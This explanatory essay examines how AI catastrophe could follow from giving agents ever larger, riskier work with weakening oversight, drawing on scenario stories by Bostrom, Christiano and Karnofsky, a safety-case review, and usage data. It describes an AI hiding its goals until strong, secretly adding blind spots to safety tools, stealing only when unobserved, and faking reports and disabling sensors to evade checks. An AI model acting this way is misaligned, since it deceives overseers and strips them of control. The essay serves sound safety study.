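# How AI catastrophe could arise from deploying AI on ever larger tasks and in riskier domains

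## What does this account of AI catastrophe claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems once mainly answered questions. Many now also write and run software, send messages and make payments. In one account of how such systems could cause a catastrophe, an organisation gives an AI system a small task. The system does well, so the organisation trusts it with larger and riskier tasks and checks its work less closely. Eventually a failure occurs that nobody can contain. This account, "the pathway" for short, does not require a sudden leap in machine intelligence or a machine that plots against its makers. Most of its steps are ordinary business decisions, and each can look sensible at the time.

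The pathway is a threat model, meaning a description of how harm could occur that is detailed enough to show where people might prevent it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes the goal of threat models for deliberate misuse of AI as giving a realistic picture of the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect. A threat model can be useful even if the harm is unlikely, just as engineers can list the ways a spacecraft could fail without predicting that it will.

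### Larger tasks and riskier domains

This account is mainly about agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or making payments. When an organisation gives an agent more to do, the agent's tasks can become larger and the domains it works in can become riskier.

In this account, AI is given tasks that are increasingly large and have increasingly high stakes. Researchers measure the size of tasks a model can handle by its task horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works. The stakes are how much harm a failure could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse.

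| | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Mistakes are costly or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Short task** | A one-line code edit | A single payment |
| **Long task** | A week-long software project | Running a power grid |

The size of a task and its stakes often rise together, but they don't have to. If an agent spends a week programming a prototype that nobody else uses and gets it completely wrong, only the week is lost, whereas a payment that takes seconds to make may be impossible to recover. Size and stakes also rise for different reasons. An agent generally needs a better model, or better tools around the model, before it can handle longer tasks, but it may need only a new password to take on riskier ones. A firm that lets an agent work on a copy of its customer database can give the same agent access to the live database in an afternoon.

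Longer tasks bring their own difficulty because an error in one action can carry into later ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes errors that spread this way and take effect outside the model. A wrong figure in a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody uses it, but an agent that gets the same figure wrong early in a job may order stock based on it an hour later.

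Autonomy is how much an AI system does without a person approving or directing each step. For example, an agent on a power grid could propose every change to a human operator or make the changes itself. Oversight is how people check what the system does, correct it and stop it.

### The loop

The pathway runs as a cycle:

1. An organisation deploys an AI system on a small task where mistakes cost little, and people check the results.
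2. The system succeeds nearly every time.
3. People come to trust it because of that record.
4. They give it a larger task, or one in a riskier domain, or both.
5. They check less of its work, since checking takes time and has lately turned up very little.
6. When something does go wrong, they repair the fault they can see and carry on.
7. The record improves, and the cycle begins again with more at stake.

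Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote a fictional version of this account in 2021. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a drier one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers looked for ways a model used inside the company could still cause severe harm.

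One route the reviewers found starts with a team that uses AI for code review, unit tests and documentation. The work is good, so the team gives the model more autonomy and checks it less. The model takes over tasks from senior engineers and eventually writes most of the new software. The engineers then no longer understand the code well enough to notice problems or step in. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and think it could happen even with a model that does what its developers want. They rate it "highly plausible" if oversight is not robust. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, with little access to the company. They relied on the history of organisational drift in other industries and did not measure any AI team.

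Repairs contribute to the loop because each one makes the system better and gives people another reason to trust it. But people can only repair faults they have noticed. If some faults appear only on long tasks or in rare conditions, an organisation can fix everything it finds for years and still use a system with those faults for its riskiest work.

### Three claims

The loop ends in catastrophe only if three things are true: some faults survive testing and repair, checks weaken as the system spreads, and the stakes rise faster than the evidence that the system is safe at those stakes. If any of these is false, the account is much weaker. A system without faults does little harm even when unchecked, strong checks catch the faults that remain, and an organisation that raises the stakes only as far as its evidence supports should be able to withstand the failures it meets.

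An example with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in one task out of 100, reviewers catch nine errors in ten, and each error they miss costs $1,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $1 per task. A few years later, the agent errs in only one task out of 1,000, but reviewers catch only half of the errors and each one they miss costs $1 million. The expected loss is now 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500 per task. The agent errs a tenth as often, but the expected loss per task is 500 times higher, and an organisation that tracked only the error rate would miss the increase.

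*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes existing risk frameworks for concentrating on making models fail less often. It argues that the harm in many past incidents came from failures that ran to completion automatically, with too few controls to stop them. Its main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The case is good evidence of the harm an ordinary fault can do at machine speed, but Knight used a conventional trading algorithm, so the case provides no evidence of how often AI agents have such faults.

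*Trustworthy Agentic AI* offers some support for the idea that stakes can rise faster than evidence. Based on a reading of the literature, it describes a "capability-trust gap", in which agents are improving faster than the methods for constraining, explaining and auditing them. This finding concerns what agents can do, and doesn't establish whether organisations give them high-stakes work before the evidence is available.

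### Iterative deployment

The loop closely resembles iterative deployment, which AI companies practice deliberately for safety. They release AI in stages and use what each stage reveals before widening its use. OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2, a language model it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). It withheld the full model for fear of malicious uses, such as fake news articles and automated spam, and released a much smaller one. By May it was calling the approach "staged release", intended to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage.

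OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and studied the models with partners during that time. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. Another partner showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI released the last version in November and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

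These stages all concerned the size of the model. GPT-2 could only write text, and OpenAI was not using the stages to give it longer or riskier tasks. The practice moved closer to the pathway in June 2020, when OpenAI opened an interface that let outside developers build applications on its models. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* later reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most.

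The fullest early statement is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI argued that deploying weaker systems first would leave fewer situations where humanity has only "one shot to get it right". It added that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans. OpenAI's 2026 version, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, pairs testing before release with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back.

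OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagree about how iterative deployment began. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the caution over GPT-2 as a product of an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage rejected this account, saying that the GPT-2 release foreshadowed iterative deployment and did not come from a belief in sudden jumps. He worried that if the lesson of GPT-2 is that caution was a mistake, a company will want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back.

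Iterative deployment and the pathway also differ over that burden of proof. Both involve deploying, watching, repairing and widening. Iterative deployment, as its defenders describe it, requires someone to learn enough from one stage to justify the next, and to be able to call a halt. In the pathway, the fact that nothing has gone badly wrong yet is treated as enough justification. A developer also has to be able to keep a system at the stage it has chosen. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began in 2022 by offering access only to a version on its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, leaked 12 days later.

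### Honest error, misalignment and scheming

Different kinds of fault could cause the damage in this pathway. The simplest is a mistake by an agent whose aims are fine. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out, causing a power cut.

Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, an AI support agent rewarded for closing customer complaints might learn to close them without solving anything, and it might do this openly, where anyone who reads the logs can see it. Scheming is misalignment in which the system deliberately hides its aims from its overseers. Writers use these terms differently, so they can seem to disagree when they don't. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly,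 against its developer's intent, whether or not it hides anything. OpenAI includes actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences, so its definition covers some honest errors.

Researchers disagree, though, about whether AI mistakes are likely to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. Barrett and colleagues think "mundane unreliability" could be enough. The first view seems right as long as the safety engineering is in place. But the remedies that Shah and colleagues list include keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying the safety of its actions and deploying in stages. Organisations on this pathway would neglect those practices, so the answer depends on whether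 they keep them up.

Scheming would make the pathway worse. Barrett and colleagues describe a misaligned model that helps to maintain the company's own safety tools and secretly adds a small blind spot, such as a pattern that makes a code scanner skip certain files. Months later, the company tests a more capable successor with the weakened tools. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, and rising. An honest system and a scheming one could build up the same spotless record before either fails. An honest error turns up whenever conditions happen to expose it, while a schemer has reason to behave well until the stakes are high.

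### How bad is a catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for "severe harm" at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They adapted it from two official scales. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, sets its threshold (by their account) at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The UK's National Protective Security Authority uses 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or economic damage in the billions of pounds. Shah and colleagues give no figure. They consider a single self-driving car crash too small to count and human extinction clearly large enough, and they leave society to decide about everything in between.

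Ordinary software has already caused more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Barrett and colleagues cite this and Knight Capital as cases of severe harm that required no stealth, although Knight's loss of under half a billion dollars falls short of their $1 billion threshold.

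An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Companies and hospitals recovered from the CrowdStrike outage. Evidence that the pathway can lead to severe harm therefore does not show that it can lead to an existential catastrophe, and the stronger claim needs a further argument. The catastrophe might come from one failure too large to recover from, or from damage that builds up over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes the second case, in which many smaller disruptions could weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off a cascade that ends in irreversible collapse. The pathway could lead to either kind of disaster, because the loop can run inside one powerful organisation or inside thousands of organisations that depend on one another.

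## How would the story run from small tasks to catastrophe?

Several writers have told this pathway as a story, and the four versions here differ mainly in the kind of AI they require. In one, a superintelligent machine turns on the people who built it. In another, the machine is worse at its job than the experts it replaces, and trusting it anyway leads to disaster. None of the four is a forecast. A story can show how one step might lead to the next, but it follows only one course of events, so it is a poor guide to how likely that course is.

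### Smarter is safer

The oldest version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. It starts with AI systems that operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles, and mostly work well. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators trace the accident to a bad judgement by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want better engineering because they think a system with more intelligence and common sense would make fewer such mistakes.

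As development continues, the engineers turn out to be right. Smarter cars have fewer accidents, and military robots that aim better do less unintended damage. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and they have real statistics to back this up.

Meanwhile, a group of researchers makes progress on a general machine intelligence that can also improve itself. Anyone who worries about it struggles to persuade others, because earlier alarms about robots proved false, whole industries and many scientific careers depend on AI, and the accident figures are evidence against the worry. The researchers carefully test the system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and its behaviour gives them more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. They then release it, and it brings about the end of humanity.

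In this story, the good record of self-driving trains and cars, which never deliberately harm anyone, leads people to trust a different kind of system with different dangers. The early accidents came from incompetence, which more intelligence fixes. But an AI can also do harm because its goals conflict with people's, and more intelligence makes this harm worse because a smarter system is better at achieving its goals. While AI systems are weak, the accident figures reflect only incompetence.

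Bostrom calls the reversal the "treacherous turn". In his scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more smoothly as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts to reshape the world to suit its own goals, without warning or provocation.

The simplest reason for an AI to behave this way is to bide its time, but Bostrom warns against reading the idea so narrowly. An AI might not even try to survive if it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something valuable and trust the next system more.

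In another of his examples, the AI does not begin by deceiving anyone. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money, so it does both, and gets better at them every year. Then it becomes smart enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Inspecting the early system would not have revealed a hidden plan, because the AI had not yet formed one.

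This argument shows that a long run of good results can still end in disaster, but not how much those results are worth as evidence. Bostrom's story also skips most of the pathway, jumping from ordinary vehicles to the release of one extraordinary machine.

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a possible path from small tasks to catastrophe, starting with customer service systems. When these systems misbehave, companies train them by provoking the bad behaviour and penalising it, and the problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market will take care of safety by itself. Later, companies give AI systems open-ended instructions, such as to find a new trading strategy, and reward whatever brings results. Some of the systems make money by breaking into other people's bank accounts. The companies penalise this too, and the incidents again become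 rarer.

But penalizing a system for a theft that somebody discovered could teach it not to steal, or only not to steal when people are likely to find out. Either lesson helps the system avoid the penalty, so the incident figures fall in both cases. In Karnofsky's story the systems learn the second lesson, while a manager at an AI company points to a chart of falling incidents and argues that a big enough model should have none at all. Christiano (2023), in the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes the same two possibilities and says it is unclear which one training would produce. He also expects that if the danger is real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

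### Judging by results

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to plot from the start. Outer alignment means that the objective developers train a system on matches what they really want, and inner alignment means that the system pursues that objective rather than another. In the story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. The systems do roughly what people train them to do, which is to make things look good to human judges who have plenty of instruments and AI help, but things can look good to those judges without being good.

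The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping. They design robots for new factories, help write the code that brings AI into other industries, and choose investments using complicated forecasts and AI-generated audits. Defence contractors use them to design drones, and everyone expects future battles to move too fast for people to follow. Investors are terrified of missing out. The US defence establishment doesn't know what a war would look like, but its first priority is for the boom to move as quickly in the United States as in China. At this stage people still broadly understand what is happening.

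Then the work gets too complicated for people to evaluate directly. They can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or assess an investment that depends on strange predictions about the economy over the next six months. So they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, account balances go up, and American cities stay safe in the war games.

Judging by results leads to the first failures. The narrator's AI financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything appear fine.

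People fix these problems without much difficulty. If an investment turns out to be a fraud, the adviser gets a large penalty, however late people discover it. If someone corrects an audit, the systems train on the corrected figures. People use satellites to check on the city. They then audit the auditors, monitor the auditors' offices and email for threats against them, and back up each camera with a hundred others. The AI systems learn that early reports are only a clue to what people will eventually conclude, and that nothing should look suspicious next year either. For a long time, the best way to ensure that is to do honest work.

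Meanwhile, people play a smaller part in the economy and understand less of it. Automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. Academics study machines that AI has designed and contribute little of their own. Chief executives decide what to delegate, but can discuss their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Even the people in charge of the automated army can't understand it. They could still shut everything down and leave the factories idle while experts investigated, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power, as its AI systems can show with good forecasts. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, and it isn't clear that anything is wrong.

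In one episode, drones become so common, and so hard to trace to an owner, that cities without automated defences would face theft, kidnapping and extortion. People see this coming and introduce rules that make attacks traceable. The rules require many more cameras and very complicated bookkeeping, which other AI systems build and maintain. The rules succeed because AI systems now avoid actions they would be held accountable for. People can see that the rules work, since nobody is dying, but they don't understand how. The same is true of the treaties between countries.

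For a while, AI watchdogs can still explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on some of the warnings. Eventually people can no longer tell real dangers from invented ones, because an AI trained to find frightening stories will always find some. When they investigate, one kind of AI auditor reports no problem, while a more sceptical kind always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms they would understand. If they take a factory apart, they find many robots and components whose purpose they can't work out.

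By this stage there is almost no chance of a disaster that would show up on camera, because the systems would forecast and avoid it. Instead, the machines exploit security flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications and destroy some of the sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres, permanently replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The rest of humanity is dead or powerless, but the measurements and reports still show nothing wrong.

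In this story, repairs lead to catastrophe because they remove only the failures people can detect. Suppose a system could fail in 100 ways and people can detect 95 of them. Once they have repaired all 95, they see no failures, although five remain. If the system then takes on more powerful roles, those five become more dangerous while people still see no failures. People in the story can reduce the number of hidden failures only by thinking of new dangers themselves. They get better at this, but far too slowly to keep up with the machines.

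### Christiano's caveats and variants

Christiano expected alignment to be easier than it is in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, society to handle AI less competently, and the outcome to be better. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points. The percentiles describe how far the story's assumptions depart from what he thought typical, so they don't mean it has a 10 to 20 percent chance of coming true.

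Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to get from a "kind of weird" world to one in which change runs away completely. The story centres on the three-year case, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a faster transition would be much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

He also doubted that society would be so competent and unified. In a messier variant, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, people shout at each other, and the means of correcting problems break down as civilization collapses. He thought this variant was worth working out but didn't attempt it.

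In other variants, the AI systems pursue different goals. If a system cares only about the data that enters its own training, it can seize the machines it runs on instead of fooling every camera in the world. If it has some unrelated goal and behaves well in training to gain power later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, it only has to keep people from taking back the resources it controls. Christiano thought failure would usually come earlier in these variants. Researchers would have more technical ways to avoid the problem, but adding and protecting sensors would help much less.

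The most important thing the story omits is alignment research. Christiano acknowledged that a huge amount of it would be going on, with help from powerful AI, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that the problem just isn't very tractable. If AI assistants can make good progress on alignment during the boom, the catastrophe may be prevented.

Christiano was somewhat more definite later, in his 2023 talk. He said the most likely route to catastrophe would unfold in a similar world, where AI is used throughout the economy before anything goes badly wrong. He called the outcomes fairly plausible but not very likely, putting them at "tens of percent". One misbehaving system wouldn't be enough, because others would oppose it or alert people, so many systems would have to fail together.

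In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said people might be unable to take the work back, because they would have no comparably efficient alternative and the AI systems could by then collectively stop them. By default, he pictured a quieter ending than the one in his story, closer to his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose orders to subordinates never come to anything, and who can never find out whom to hold responsible.

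### One company

Christiano's scenario requires AI to run much of the economy, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one that requires only a single company. Engineers there give AI more and more of their work because it does the work well, until they no longer understand their own software. The reviewers expect the same thing to happen in AI research, where a model starts as an assistant and ends up automating much of AI development, including the search for new ways to train and design models.

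A company could lose control in this way even if the AI never resisted. The only capability the model needs is agency, the ability to act on its own, which developers build in because customers want it.

This was a problem for Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was extremely good at acting covertly and understood its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Tests of those abilities would not reveal whether engineers had stopped understanding their code. The reviewers think this kind of drift matters most where mistakes can go unnoticed and do great damage, such as in tools for testing model safety, security software and the systems that train new models.

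Barrett and colleagues class over-reliance as a "precursor", which does no harm by itself but weakens a company's defences and makes some other route to harm more likely and more damaging. That harm could come about as in another of their examples, where an engineer gives a coding agent broad access and lets it work on systems close to the live ones. The agent changes some settings, such as how the system routes traffic, and submits the changes with a plausible summary. They pass the automated checks, and a human reviewer approves them without noticing that they make an outage much more likely. An ordinary rise or fall in demand then sets off a cascade of failures in Google Cloud, which disrupts payment processors, airlines and healthcare systems.

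The reviewers consider this example moderately plausible if the company has no other layers of defence. An engineer who understood the system well might have caught the change, or might at least know how to undo it quickly, but after years of drift there may be no such engineer. The damage would resemble the CrowdStrike outage, so this version explains severe harm much better than existential catastrophe.

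### Mediocre AI

The fourth version is a short story in which the AI never becomes especially intelligent. A corporation buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99 percent of the architects and replaces them with a chatbot. A property developer designs a block of flats by talking to it. The chatbot is friendly, its pictures look wonderful, and the price is very low.

The building is awful. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no room for a boiler, and the ventilation is wrong for the climate, so the flats fill with mould. In most versions of the pathway, people would now repair the AI, but here they have little reason to, because the developer still makes more money than he would have with real architects, and the tenants suffer from the mistakes. The corporation loses money on each job, but its investors expect it to dominate the market. It also employs hidden workers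 to take over when customers become frustrated with the chatbot, which makes the technology look better than it is.

The same thing happens in medicine, teaching, urban planning and science. Professionals protest, and the companies portray them as Luddites protecting their jobs. People who rely on AI for their thinking gradually lose the ability to notice that its answers are poor. Planes crash after most air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and blackouts become common after the electricity experts are gone. Officials and companies blame somebody else for these failures.

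Finally, a military reformer in the US government takes a chatbot's advice and adds AI to the nuclear early-warning system. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system performs well in more than a million hours of simulation. Someone connects it to the launch system, and a few months later the AI mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The author thinks this story is very unlikely. People would have to be far more receptive to AI than they are, and the author expects a public backlash to bring in regulation long before the catastrophe. So the story also needs a small group of very rich people to take control of politics and the media. Still, the author finds it more believable than most stories of AI doom. The AI only has to be good enough to fool people, and a perfectly friendly AI could cause the disaster by being bad at its job. Better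 AI wouldn't remove the problem if people's trust grew faster than the AI's abilities.

The commentary that accompanies the story lists real cases of people using AI for work it couldn't do, and some of them make the story's ending less plausible. For instance, when the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced staff with a chatbot, the chatbot advised people with eating disorders to lose weight. The association had misjudged the technology, as people do in the story, but it noticed the mistake and soon shut the chatbot down.

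### What the four versions share

| | Smarter is safer | Judging by results | One company | Mediocre AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First success** | Smarter vehicles have fewer accidents | Automated factories and investments bring a boom | AI does good work on code review, tests and documentation | A chatbot designs attractive buildings cheaply |
| **Early failure** | Crashes, and drone attacks on civilians | A Ponzi scheme, false accounts and a faked war-game report | None needed | Unlivable flats, then plane crashes and blackouts |
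| **Response** | Make the AI smarter | Add penalties, sensors and audits | Give the AI more autonomy and check it less | Hide the faults and dismiss the experts |
| **Why the checks fail** | The AI behaves well in tests while it is weak | AI systems run the checks, and nobody understands them | Engineers no longer understand the work they approve | The people who could spot errors have gone |
| **Ending** | One AI takes over | AI systems disable the sensors, and people die or lose all power | Severe harm, such as a vast outage | Accidental nuclear war |

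In all four, AI does well by whatever measure people are using at the time, so they give it more to do. The final failure is one their measure doesn't cover.

The versions differ on whether the story needs early failures or careless people. Early failures and repairs are central to Christiano's story, but the engineers in the company can drift into trouble without a single alarming incident. Bostrom's researchers test their machine thoroughly, and the society in Christiano's story works harder and harder at checking until it can no longer check the work. More diligence would help the company a lot, but it might do very little in Christiano's world, where people need a better way to check and don't have one.

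Some of the steps come with arguments. Bostrom explains how a rule that has always worked could reverse, Christiano explains how repairs could leave only the failures that nobody can detect, and Barrett and colleagues explain how an organisation could lose control of a system that isn't resisting. These are good arguments, but only for the claim that these steps could happen.

The writers mostly assume that nobody stops the deployment. Bostrom calls the outcome "preordained" because people have invested too much to stop. Christiano gives a better reason, military competition with China, but he assumes how strong that competition is. Barrett and colleagues make their judgement conditional on weak oversight, which leaves open whether oversight would be weak. The story of mediocre AI depends on removing democratic opposition altogether.

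They also assume that people learn too little from the early failures. A reader of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* challenged this in the comments, arguing that if an AI steals money, the bank will notice and call the police. The reader added that developers could separate the system that makes plans from the one that carries them out, so that a person could reject a plan involving theft. The reader also thought the story improbable because it needs so many things to go wrong together. Karnofsky replied that such precautions are slow and expensive. He said companies have to take them to get usable results while AI is unreliable, but will be more and more tempted to cut them as it improves. He added that the harm may happen without people ever seeing it.

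The reader is probably right about bank robbery, because the bank can tell that money is missing. Karnofsky's reply is more convincing for harm that no victim can easily detect. For example, if AI-written changes slowly made a company's safety tests less sensitive, the only visible effect might be that more models passed.

The last step, from failure to catastrophe, has the least support. Bostrom's scenario requires an AI too powerful for anyone to resist. Christiano's requires AI systems across the whole economy to turn on people together, and he gives few details of how they would do it. In the story of mediocre AI, catastrophe happens because someone connects an unreliable warning system to nuclear weapons.

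## How far has AI been given larger and riskier work, and what drives this?

All four stories assume that people keep giving AI larger and riskier work. We can now partly check this assumption against records of how people use agents. So far, the records show clearer growth in the size of the work than in its stakes, except in AI research, where both seem to be rising fast.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of data. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email.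 The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers saw only isolated actions because they couldn't reliably link them into sessions. For privacy reasons they also couldn't read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

### Longer tasks

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

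It then fell somewhat. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which may have brought in people with different habits. Anthropic also suspects that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays and then returned to narrower tasks at work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) slightly supports this guess, since it found that Claude Code users do less debugging and data storage work at weekends, and more gaming and quantitative trading.

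Time is a rough measure of how much work people hand over, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and a slow test can make a turn run long. A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used measures that depend less on speed. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to build it.

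The follow-up also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average rose by 27 percent over the seven months. These estimates are coarse, but they rose in almost every kind of work, so a shift towards expensive kinds of work can't explain the whole increase. The study left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which account for a substantial share of use and probably have the most autonomy.

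### The deployment overhang

The longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, their length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic thinks users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

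Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares its figures with those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. But Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because a task horizon is measured in human working time and METR's tests have no real-world consequences.

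That horizon is also measured at a 50 percent success rate. An employer wouldn't normally say that someone can handle a job they fail at half the time, so some of the overhang may be sensible caution. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI also argue that AI models can do more than people ask of them. All these companies sell AI and would benefit if their customers closed the gap.

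If the overhang is real, AI can be given more autonomy without a new model. For example, a customer could switch off human approval on an existing model months after its release. If the developer reviews safety at each release, this change would not trigger a review.

### Riskier domains

To measure stakes, the researchers had Claude score each API action for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. They then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores. These are some of the groups with unusually high scores for one or the other:

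| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Agents have been used in risky domains, or at least in simulations of them. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest actions in its data were security tests. The scores are also better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

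Most actions were much less risky. Nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, but they include things like emailing a customer, which needn't be dangerous.

People were less involved in the harder tasks. Claude detected some human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, or too low, because a customer's staff may check the work later, which Anthropic can't see.

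The study has other limits. It covers only one company's models. It counts actions, so a programming job with hundreds of small edits weighs far more than a single bank transfer, which exaggerates the share of software engineering. It is also a snapshot, so it can't show whether the stakes are rising.

The follow-up study provides some evidence on that point, although it measured the value of tasks, not their risk. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. A mistake in a live system can take effect immediately, so the shift probably raised the stakes. But Anthropic doesn't know what happened after the sessions ended, and some of that software may have had no users.

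Much of the evidence on government and infrastructure consists of plans and individual examples. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reported in November that the government of the United Arab Emirates had announced that agents will run 50 percent of the public sector. That could mean anything from booking appointments to deciding who receives benefits. In the same article, the head of the cybersecurity company HelpAG said the company had introduced more than 20 agents in its security operations centre within six months. Other agents supervise them, and a person remains accountable.

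### AI research

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, list AI research and development as a high-stakes use of AI, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. An error in that research could affect every system it helps produce. Companies also report the fastest growth in this use.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person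 supervises. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

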